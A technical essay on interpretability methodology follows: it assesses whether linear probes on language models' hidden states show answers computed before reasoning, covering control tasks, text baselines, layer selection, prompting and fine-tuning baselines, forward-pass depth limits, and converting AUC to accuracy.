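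Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks, arguing that memorising is part of knowing a language and that the best solution to such a task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. The vectors make words easy to tell apart, which helps a probe learn random tags too. Control tasks are still standard, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

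That reading doesn't apply to early probes. A control task works because words recur. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus whatever guessing gets on the rest. When every test item is a new question, that share is zero. If we assign "odd" and "even" to digit strings at random, no probe can do better than 50% on new strings. An early probe that scores 80% will then have a selectivity of 30 points, whether it reads a finished answer, does the counting or uses the length of the string. To make the control informative, we would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, for example by calling all 14-digit strings "odd" and all 15-digit strings "even".

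Choosing a layer by its test score can also inflate a probe's accuracy. With 500 test questions, the score of a probe that guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 50%. If researchers train a probe on each of 64 layers and report the best test score, they can expect about 55% from luck alone, or somewhat less because neighbouring layers give similar results. Repeating the search with shuffled labels measures this effect. *Why2Speak* (2026), about models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, avoids the problem by using only the training questions to choose the layer.

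### Better controls

The most direct control is the text-only classifier, which tests whether an answer can be guessed from the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer. The basic text classifier counts words and pairs of words, gives rarer ones more weight, and fits a linear classifier to the weighted counts. The paper also tries features such as the question's length and the number of digits in it, and compares the probe with the strongest baseline.

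A text classifier can be too weak for a fair comparison, because any probe will beat it. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUC of 0.83 on whether a text is positive or negative, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses hidden states. Word counts can't handle phrases like "not bad", so the hidden states clearly help, but they help by capturing the meaning of ordinary sentences. The number of training labels also matters. For detecting toxic text, the word-count classifier's AUC rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000, so a text classifier should get at least as many labels as the probe.

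Some probes pass the test. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on hidden states to identify which operation a passage of reasoning performs, and they beat the best text classifier overall on all three models. They did not beat it at identifying when a model breaks a problem into parts, a step that models tend to introduce with stock phrases. These probes read reasoning that the model had already written, so they don't show that the model had planned any of it in advance.

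We could also apply the same probe to the model's embedding layer, where the model has turned each token into a vector but has not yet combined the vectors. If the probe does as well there as at layer 40, the layers in between have not made the answer any easier to extract. However, Cox and colleagues read the state at a colon that ends every prompt, and a colon's embedding is the same whatever the question was, so the control could only score at chance. A fair control would give the probe the embeddings of all the question's tokens, for instance their average.

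Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison for grammar, between BERT and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT carried more extractable information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

An untrained network is another useful comparison because its states mix information from the whole question without any learned skill. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and with 97.2% and 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's two trained layers, so most of the score did not depend on what those layers had learned.

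The states of a different trained model provide a harder test, because they also encode the question's meaning. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses this comparison to study whether a model's hidden states can predict its errors. It divides the information in a state into a public part, such as the question's topic, which any model could extract from the question, and a private part, such as whether this model recalled a fact. If Gemma's states predict Qwen's final answer as well as Qwen's own states do, the probe is probably using the public part. But two capable models may both have computed the correct answer, in which case each model's states will predict the other's answer very well. The comparison is therefore most useful on questions where the two models' final answers differ.

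Finally, researchers can train a probe on one type of question and test it on another. A probe that has learned to detect the answer "odd" in questions about the number of 7s should also work for the number of 3s, or of vowels in a sentence, while one that relies on a quirk of the digit strings should fail. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran this kind of test on 25 tasks. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning, inserted each into a run where the model had to answer directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the inserted state. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks requiring the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks requiring a different type. So the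 probes had learned something that applied across tasks, but a good part of each score was specific to the task.

In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.4% of a set of multi-step arithmetic problems correctly without reasoning, while the probe's AUC was 0.88. The two figures measure performance on different tasks. The probe predicted which hidden states from the reasoning would help if inserted, not the answers to the problems, and a classifier can do that well without being able to solve any of the problems.

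### Predicting success before the first word

Afzal and colleagues made one of the best-known claims that a model's states reveal the outcome of its reasoning in advance. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reason through maths problems and marked each final answer right or wrong. They then trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict the mark from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The problems came from collections of algebra questions (AQuA), competition problems (Olympiad) and Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12). The researchers selected problems so that each model got half of them right, which means that guessing scores 50%.

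The control was a BERT-based classifier that reads the text of the prompt but has no access to the hidden states of Llama or Mistral.

| Model and problems | Text only (BERT) | Early probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 7.3 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 2.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 4.6 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 3.0 |
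| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 1.6 |

The probe scored higher than BERT in all six comparisons, and Afzal and colleagues conclude that the states encode information about intermediate calculations that BERT can't get from the text. But in five of the six, BERT's improvement over guessing was more than two thirds as large as the probe's. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The probe's scores also come from its best-performing layers, and no such selection was made for BERT.

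The larger differences are probably real, but Llama could produce them without calculating anything. Like Dong and colleagues' "answer confidence" probe, this one may just be detecting difficult problems, and Llama can probably distinguish hard maths problems from easy ones better than the much smaller BERT. The probe's 76.4% on Olympiad problems also isn't comparable with Llama's 17.7% when it answered them without reasoning, because the probe only chooses between "right" and "wrong", while the model has to produce the solution.

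Afzal and colleagues also applied their probe at later points in the reasoning. For Llama on AQuA, accuracy rose from 60% before the first word to 69.4% at the end. On Olympiad problems, it barely changed, from 76.4% to 75.9%. They suggest that the model encodes the key information early. Another explanation is that the probe estimates the problem's difficulty at every stage and can't check a solution, even a complete one.

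The researchers tested whether the answer itself was available early by interrupting Llama and telling it to give the correct answer in two or three words if it already had it. After 30% of the reasoning on Olympiad problems, only 21 of 100 answers matched the ones Llama gave when allowed to finish. At that stage, the probe could predict success with about 74% accuracy. The interruption itself interfered with answering, since only 57 answers matched even after 99% of the reasoning. Still, the experiment provides no sign that the model had most of its answers early on, and it shows that a probe can often predict success at a stage when the model, if interrupted, usually doesn't give its final answer.

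### When a control changes the conclusion

In *Why2Speak*, a model has to decide whether to intervene, and a probe can predict the decision from hidden states before the reasoning starts. A classifier that uses word counts from the prompt does almost as well, so the probe's early accuracy is not enough to show that the model has already decided. After the reasoning, the probe beats the text classifier by much more. *Why2Speak* therefore attributes the early prediction largely to the input and concludes that further information about the decision appears during the reasoning.

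A larger reversal needs more cautious interpretation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for some facts). The probe was 100% accurate, but each type of question came from its own dataset. When the researchers removed from the hidden states everything a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

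They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task. But the dataset and the type of reasoning coincided perfectly, so removing one was bound to remove the other, even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment shows that the 100% accuracy was no evidence for such a representation, but it doesn't rule one out. A transfer test with a second deductive dataset could have distinguished the effect of the dataset from that of the type of reasoning.

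*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that, like Afzal and colleagues' probe, predicts whether an answer will be correct, but does so from the hidden states of the first 48 tokens of the response. It did far better than a baseline that used only the probabilities the model had assigned to its tokens. When the baseline also included six features of the question, its AUC was 0.681, against 0.683 for the hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUC by only about 0.05. Features of the question could thus account for much of what had looked like the model's foreknowledge of its own errors.

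The paper then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that features of the question couldn't help distinguish them. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval: 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The sample is small, but the probe must have used something about the particular run. This test doesn't work for a probe that reads the end of the prompt, because the hidden state there is the same every time the model gets the question. Such a probe has to make the same prediction whether the run ends in "odd" or "even".

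## What direct-answer accuracy measures

A probe can outscore direct answering by a wide margin either because the probe does well or because direct answering does badly. On some tasks, models that answer without reasoning get fewer questions right than random guessing would, so a probe that has learned only the list of possible answers could outscore them.

### Scores below guessing

Xu, Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on eleven tasks besides Parity. In Cycle, the model gets a list of arrows that connect points in either one large loop or two smaller ones, and has to say whether a path leads from one point to another. In Subsum, it has to find the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without using any two neighbours, and then give the last digit of that sum. The other three tasks below are multiple-choice versions of competition maths (AIME), school maths (GSM8K) and everyday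 knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| Subsum | 10% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 94.7% |
| AIME | 20% | 3.3% | 33.3% | 76.7% |
| GSM8K | 20% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 76.8% | 77.6% | 82.3% |

Picking a digit at random gets 10% on Subsum, which is 9.4 percentage points above Qwen3-8B's direct-answer accuracy, even though guessing uses no hidden states. A probe therefore has to beat both guessing and direct answering before the probe-direct gap means anything.

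Chance could account for the Parity scores, since 46.8% on 500 questions is within one and a half standard deviations of guessing. The Cycle scores are odder, because two models of different sizes both got exactly 45.4%. Perhaps both models gave the same answer to nearly every question, and that answer was correct for 227 of the 500.

Qwen3-8B got only about three of 500 Subsum questions right. Guessing at random would get about 50 right, as would always answering 4, so neither explanation accounts for its score. The most likely cause is the format of its answers. The prompt asks for only the last digit of the sum, so a model that outputs 84 when the answer is 4 may get no credit even though it found the right sum.

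Direct-answer accuracy is only a lower bound on what a forward pass can do. If a model reliably gives the right answer straight after the prompt, one pass is enough to compute it. If the model gives a wrong answer, the pass may not have computed the right one, or the researchers may have asked in a way that didn't elicit it.

Part of any score is luck, and that has to come off first. Suppose a model can answer a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)g, which gives

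s = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

For Qwen3-32B, s is 72% on CommonsenseQA and 36% on GSM8K. On Parity, s is slightly negative, so it gives no evidence that the model can do any of the task in one pass.

### Changing how the question is asked

Format errors lower direct-answer accuracy. If a model would get the parity right for 70% of strings but begins one reply in five with something other than "odd" or "even", a grader that accepts only those two words will record an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. A probe trained on Parity can't make this mistake because "odd" and "even" are its only possible outputs. Researchers can remove the disadvantage by comparing only the model's probabilities for those two words and taking the more probable one as its answer.

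The model may still be biased toward one answer. Suppose it gives "even" a probability of 90% when the count is even and 60% when the count is odd. It will then answer "even" every time and score 50%, although its probabilities separate the two kinds of string perfectly. With a few labelled strings, researchers could move the threshold to 75%, and the same model would score 100%. A probe learns its threshold during training, so it needs no separate correction.

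Some models don't answer directly even when the prompt tells them to. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, had to leave Qwen2.5-7B out of some of their tests because it kept writing out its reasoning. They were studying how many steps a model can carry out in a single forward pass, using a path-finding task. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central node, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. It sees the graph as a shuffled list of connections between randomly numbered nodes:

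- centre: 12
- connections: 31–8, 12–5, 8–44, 12–31, 5–27, 27–19
- target: 44

Tracing back from 44 leads to 8, then 31, then the centre, so the answer is 31. All branches look the same from the centre, and there is no shortcut when each branch has three or more nodes (here each has three). The number of nodes per branch therefore sets the number of steps, which Xu, Jettkant and Ruis call the planning depth.

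Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised s, averaged over graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. At depth 3, it rose from 0.68 to 0.93 for GPT-4o and from 0.23 to 0.50 for Qwen3-32B. At depth 6, it rose from 0.19 to 0.63 for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. The examples can't have given away any answers, because each graph has its own random numbering. They can only have clarified the task, how to answer it, or which method to use.

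Models trained to reason need a different approach. Researchers can insert an empty reasoning block, so that the model continues as if it had finished thinking, or cut its reasoning short and make it answer there. They can also replace the reasoning with something meaningless, as Cox and colleagues did with an ellipsis. Forcing an answer in these ways may put the model in a situation that was rare in its training, which may be why Llama so often failed to give its final answer when Afzal and colleagues interrupted it near the end of its reasoning.

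### Repeating the question and adding filler

Hidden states draw only on earlier tokens, so a model that gets the digits before the question has to process them before it reaches the instruction to count the 7s. Repeating the whole prompt solves this problem because every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested prompt repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons without reasoning and never significantly reduced it. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

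The largest reported gain was on a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50. Adding a second copy of the question raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%, still without any written reasoning. A researcher who had tested only the plain prompt would have concluded that the model mostly couldn't do this task in one pass. A probe that scored 90% would then have seemed to reveal knowledge the model couldn't use in a direct answer, although it could do so when the question was repeated.

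When the models reasoned first, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. So part of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks may come from rereading, which direct answering doesn't normally allow.

Researchers can also add text with no content. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed rows of dots, numbers in sequence or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. They tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question.

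| Question | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A chain of equations (ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and so on) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had earlier found the same effect in commercial models. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

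The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute but no information about the question. When the filler is part of the prompt, the model processes it in the same forward pass as everything else. So DeepSeek V3 could solve at least 61% of the equation problems in one pass, although it solved only half that many when asked in the usual way.

Filler doesn't always help. Leviathan and colleagues padded their prompts with full stops to the length of a repeated prompt and saw no improvement. Their models included DeepSeek V3, which Brauer and colleagues also tested. The results might differ because Brauer and colleagues used questions with several dependent steps, or because their prompts contained five worked examples with filler. In their experiments, filler placed before the question didn't help, and scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion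 parameters gained four points on the last-letter questions and nothing on addition.

The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model. Brauer and colleagues forced it to answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning block. Adding filler after the block, either counting tokens or dots, raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. Its accuracy when forced to answer immediately after the block therefore underestimates what it could do without written reasoning.

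### Giving the model the probe's labels

All these methods still leave the probe with the advantage of its labelled training questions. The obvious way to match that is to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on the same questions and labels until it answers directly as well as it can. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis did this with 2,000 graphs per setting for Qwen3-32B, fewer than the 4,000 problems per task that Xu, Yu and colleagues had available for their probes. These are the model's direct-answer accuracies at depth 4, converted from the values of s:

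| Branches | Guessing | No examples | Three solved examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 57% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 38% | 47% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 27% | 38% | 97% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 33% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 18% | 100% |

If a probe trained on 2,000 labels got 80% of the two-branch graphs right, it would outscore direct answering by 30 percentage points when the model answered without examples and by 23 points when it answered with examples, but it would score 20 points below direct answering after fine-tuning. A paper could therefore present the same probe as evidence of a hidden plan by reporting only the first comparison, or as evidence against one by reporting only the last.

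The fine-tuned model's accuracy is the closest comparison for the probe's, because both learn from labeled examples. A model's output layer scores each token by rescaling the numbers in the final hidden state and taking a weighted sum of them. A linear probe also takes a weighted sum, but researchers fit its weights to one task, while the output layer has to work for every text the model might continue. The probe learns from the labels which answers are possible, how common each one is, where to put the threshold and which features of the question predict the answer. Without fine-tuning, the model gets at most a few labeled examples.

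The probe and the fine-tuned model should be trained on the same kind of labels as well as the same number. If the probe is trained to predict the model's own answers, the fine-tuned model should learn to output the answers that the original model reached after reasoning, including the wrong ones. Otherwise, predicting the model's mistakes counts toward the probe's score but not the baseline's. Xu, Yu and colleagues included a separately fine-tuned baseline for one of their two main models, but not for Qwen3-32B.

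Fine-tuning, however, can adjust billions of weights across all layers, whereas a linear probe on Qwen3-32B has 5,120 weights for each answer and reads one hidden state. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model a computation that the original model never performed. This seems to have happened in the path-finding task. During training, accuracy rose to the level of guessing and stayed there, then jumped to near-perfect if the model found a method. The 100% in the table shows that a model of this design can trace four steps in one pass, but not that the original Qwen3-32B was already doing so and failing to report the result. If a probe scores below a fine-tuned model, its score can be explained without a hidden answer, though the probe may still have found something.

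Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to what a forward pass can do. Qwen3-8B learned the depth-4 graphs with three, four, five or ten branches almost perfectly, but not the ones with two, which are smaller. GPT-4o learned depth-5 graphs with five branches but not with four. These failures seem to come from the training process, so even the matched baseline is only a lower bound on what a forward pass can do.

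Another mismatch is that the fine-tuned model is prompted to answer immediately, while an early probe usually reads a state from a run in which the model is about to reason. A model that is about to write out its count of 7s may not need to compute it in advance. The direct prompt could therefore trigger a computation that doesn't happen before reasoning, and direct answering would then overstate what the model had worked out at that point.

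### When outputs lag behind internal states

Better prompts and fine-tuning can make a probe-direct gap disappear, but some gaps between outputs and hidden states persist under a careful comparison. The strongest case comes from work on factual knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more facts than they express. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers and measured how well a given score S separates the two:

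K = the share of pairs (correct answer a, wrong answer b) for which S(a) > S(b).

K is the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. With 2 correct phrasings and 50 wrong answers, there are 100 pairs, so K is 0.7 if the correct answer ranks higher in 70 of them. An external score uses only the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating an answer or the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden states as it processes the question together with a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* when K is higher for the internal score than for any external one.

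"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open models on questions they had to answer from memory. Scores from a probe of the model's internal activations were better than scores based on its outputs by an average of 40% in relative terms (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

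This is a much better design than comparing a probe's accuracy with direct-answer accuracy. Both scores rank the same answers, so bad formatting doesn't count against the model, and the classifier doesn't get to choose from a short list while the model has to produce an answer from scratch. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, while the external scores used none. The classifier also reads each candidate answer before judging it. Recognising that "Canberra" is right is easier than coming up with it, and an early probe has to make its prediction before any candidate appears.

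In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found a similar discrepancy. They trained probes to detect errors in a model's answers, then generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model did not tend to give the correct answer, including some where it usually gave the same wrong one. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate an incorrect one. But the probes generalised poorly from one dataset to another, so they were probably not detecting a general signal for truth.

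Both studies make it reasonable to believe that a model's hidden states can contain information before its outputs reflect it. They are weaker evidence that a model has an answer before it starts to reason, because their probes read states in which a candidate answer is already present.

### Recalling a fact and computing a result

The studies also rely mostly on facts that a model could have stored during training. When it reads a question about the capital of Australia, its hidden state may contain some evidence for "Canberra" even though its output layer ranks "Sydney" higher. A classifier with better weights can then find the right answer, because nothing more has to be computed. The model can't have stored the parity of a new string of digits. If the forward pass doesn't carry out the count, a probe can find the parity only by computing the rest itself.

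The addition questions from Brauer and colleagues require both recall and computation. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to recall 74 and 6 and then compute 80. The researchers looked for these numbers with a *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to see which token each state makes most likely. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn to do the addition itself.

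When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number tended to appear at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. The sum might still have been present, because a logit lens can miss a number represented in a form that the model's output layer can't decode. Even so, a probe for the atomic number of tungsten could score far higher on these questions than the model's direct answers, even if the model did not have the final answer.

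This suggests that the work on hidden knowledge applies only partly to reasoning tasks. A hidden state may contain every fact a maths problem requires, and a probe may detect them, before the model has combined any of them. Whether the model can also combine them before it writes its first word depends on how many steps this takes, where each step uses the result of the previous one.

### How much fits into one forward pass

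Most language models are built on a kind of network called a transformer. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can compute. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. These circuits can have more gates as the input gets longer, but a signal can pass through only a fixed number of them in a row. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that such circuits can't solve some problems with long chains of dependent steps once the inputs are long enough.

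Xu, Yu and colleagues cite this work when they explain why direct answering is near chance on Parity and Cycle. For Parity, the argument doesn't hold. Let T₁ be a gate that outputs 1 if the string has at least one 7, T₂ a gate that outputs 1 if it has at least two, and so on. Then

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

equals 1 if the number of 7s is odd and 0 if it is even. With nine 7s, the first nine gates output 1 and the alternating sum is 1. With eight, it is 0. The gates T₁, T₂ and so on can all work at the same time, so a longer string needs more gates but no more depth. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out parity in a single pass. A more likely explanation for Qwen3's failure is that its training never led it to such a method.

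Cycle is a better example, because following arrows from point to point seems to require doing one step after another. But the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the lists in Cycle have at most 100 arrows, so the theorem doesn't establish how many steps a particular 64-layer model can do.

The filler results are consistent with this explanation. Extra tokens in the prompt give a model more positions to compute at in parallel, but no more layers. On the chains of equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with or without filler, and that filler only spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

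Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured the limit. They trained each model on graphs of only one depth and gave it no credit for partial progress, so it couldn't learn an easy case first and build on it. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to trace three steps. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to trace five, despite being thousands of times larger. GPT-5.4, which they couldn't fine-tune, traced five steps without examples and seven with three examples in the prompt.

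The figure of five for GPT-5.4 is probably too low, because the test for each number of branches used only 100 graphs and required a score that guessing would match one time in 100,000. At depth 6, GPT-5.4 didn't pass for any of the five numbers of branches. But across all five, it answered about 208 of 500 questions correctly, where guessing would get about 138. That is more than seven standard deviations above chance, so GPT-5.4 could evidently trace some six-step paths without examples.

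The models could also carry out more steps than they could learn directly. After fine-tuning on shorter paths, the best models performed above chance at up to eight steps, but they did no better than guessing when trained on six-, seven- or eight-step problems from the start. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis therefore distinguish between discovering a method and executing it. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers traced at least 15 steps in one pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. The limits they found reflect what models discover when training rewards only the final answer, not the most the architecture could do.

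When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis instead trained the language models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models learned to handle 20-step paths within 20 training updates. An early probe for the final answer should do poorly on paths that long, unless the model had learned an unusually deep method. If the probe did well, a shortcut in the graphs would be the first explanation to check.

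## Putting the accuracies on one scale

One of the four tasks in Cox and colleagues' study of early probes is Logical Deduction. A typical question gives the order of three books on a shelf and asks whether a statement about that order is plausible. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of these questions right when it answered directly, and the early probe had an AUC of 0.878. Subtracting one from the other does not give a valid probe-direct gap of 22 percentage points, because the first figure is an accuracy against the correct answer and the second is an AUC against whatever answer Gemma gave after reasoning. The subtraction makes sense only when both figures use the same target and metric, and even then chance and the choice of layer can produce a gap.

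### Which answer counts as right

Predicting the model's mistakes raises an own-answer probe's accuracy. Suppose a model answered "odd" to every Parity question after reasoning. A probe that always output "odd" would match the model's answers 100% of the time, while the model's direct-answer accuracy might be 50%. The probe would then outscore direct answering by 50 points, even though neither the probe nor the model could tell odd from even.

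Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained separate probes to predict the first digit of a model's answer and the first digit of the true sum. The probes read Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the equals sign as it added three-digit numbers. The researchers selected 800 problems so that the model got the first digit right in about half of them. A probe that perfectly predicted the model's digit would therefore have matched the true digit only about half the time. Yet the best probes for each target were more than 90% accurate in the deepest layers. The researchers doubt that the state contains a clean copy of the true sum, and think it more likely that the probes refine partial information that the model fails to turn into its output. These probes read the state just before the answer, so they are not early probes, but they show how much a score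 can depend on its target.

To put the two accuracies on one scale, researchers can score both the probe and the direct answer against the correct answer, or score both against the model's answer after reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the second standard in *Reasoning Theater*, with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model choose an option, and compared both this forced answer and the probe's prediction with the option the model eventually chose. If a model would have answered correctly at once but reasons its way to a mistake, its direct answer is right by the first standard and wrong by the second. The second standard is closer to the question of a hidden plan, because that question is about the answer the model eventually gives, whether or not it is correct.

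Some probes, such as those of Afzal and colleagues, predict whether the model will be right, rather than predicting the correct answer or the model's own answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier probe of this kind, by Cencerrado and colleagues, which reads the hidden state right after the question and does better than chance on trivia. On a yes-or-no question, knowing that the model will be wrong reveals the correct answer only if you also know the model's answer, which nobody does at the start of the reasoning. The accuracy of such a probe should therefore not be used to calculate a probe-direct gap.

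Correctness labels can also overstate what a model knows. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) collected six answers to each factual question, five of them sampled at random, and trained a probe to predict whether at least one was correct. The paper notes that this label shows whether the model can reach a correct answer, not whether it knows the fact. If a model had a 20% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, six independent attempts would include at least one correct answer for 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74% of questions.

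*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that many of its correctness labels for school maths problems reflected whether the solution fit within the token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens per solution, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on the 224-token labels could score well by predicting which solutions would be long.

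### From AUC to accuracy

Accuracy depends on how common each answer is. Mehrafarin and Konstas inserted hidden states from a model's reasoning into runs where it had to answer directly. Only 17% of the states from Llama-3.1-8B led to a correct answer, so a program that always predicted failure would have scored 83%. They reported AUC instead, which doesn't depend on how common each class is. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports a smaller case of the same problem. Its early probe for four-option questions scored 26.6%, above the 25% expected from random guessing but below the 27.6% from always choosing the most common position.

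To compare an AUC with direct-answer accuracy, we have to convert it, which requires assumptions. Suppose that the probe's scores for "yes" answers and for "no" answers each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that both curves have the same width, and that their centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The difference between two random scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as a single score's, so the chance that a random "yes" scores above a random "no" is

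AUC = Φ(*d* / √2).

If the two answers are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the centres, which gives

accuracy = Φ(*d* / 2) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2).

For an AUC of 0.878, *d* is 1.65 and the accuracy is 79.5%. The distributions may have other shapes, in which case the accuracy at the best threshold could be anywhere from about 75% to 88%, provided that the classes are balanced and a higher score always makes "yes" more likely.

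The conversion from AUC to accuracy depends on how common each outcome is. The probes on Llama had an average AUC of 0.84. If scores are normally distributed and the outcomes are equally common, that corresponds to an accuracy of 76%, which is 26 points better than guessing. If only 17% of the cases are successes, the same AUC corresponds to an accuracy of 86%, only 3 points better than always predicting failure. Subtracting direct-answer accuracy from 86% instead of 76% would make the probe look more impressive even though it improves less on guessing.

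### How much chance limits a probe

The software that runs a language model often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Cox and colleagues generated all their answers this way, so Gemma may answer "yes" to a question on one run and "no" on the next. An early probe reads the same hidden state each time, so its best strategy is to predict the answer that the model gives most often. The highest agreement it can reach is therefore

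ceiling = average over all questions of the most common answer's probability.

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to 70% of questions, and on the other 30% it gives one answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time. The ceiling is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%, so a probe that scores 85% is close to the best possible accuracy.

Sampling can also create a gap in the probe's favour. Suppose that direct answering and reasoning give "yes" and "no" with the same probabilities on every question, and that 30% of questions are split 60/40 while the rest always get the same answer. A sampled direct answer then matches a sampled reasoned answer on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the 60/40 questions, and on 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 85.6% of all questions. A probe that always predicts the more probable answer could still reach 88%. The gap can be much larger when accuracy is measured against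 the correct answer. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on every question, its sampled answers are right 60% of the time, while a probe that always predicts the more probable answer scores 100%. Most of this advantage disappears if the researchers take the model's most probable direct answer instead of sampling one.

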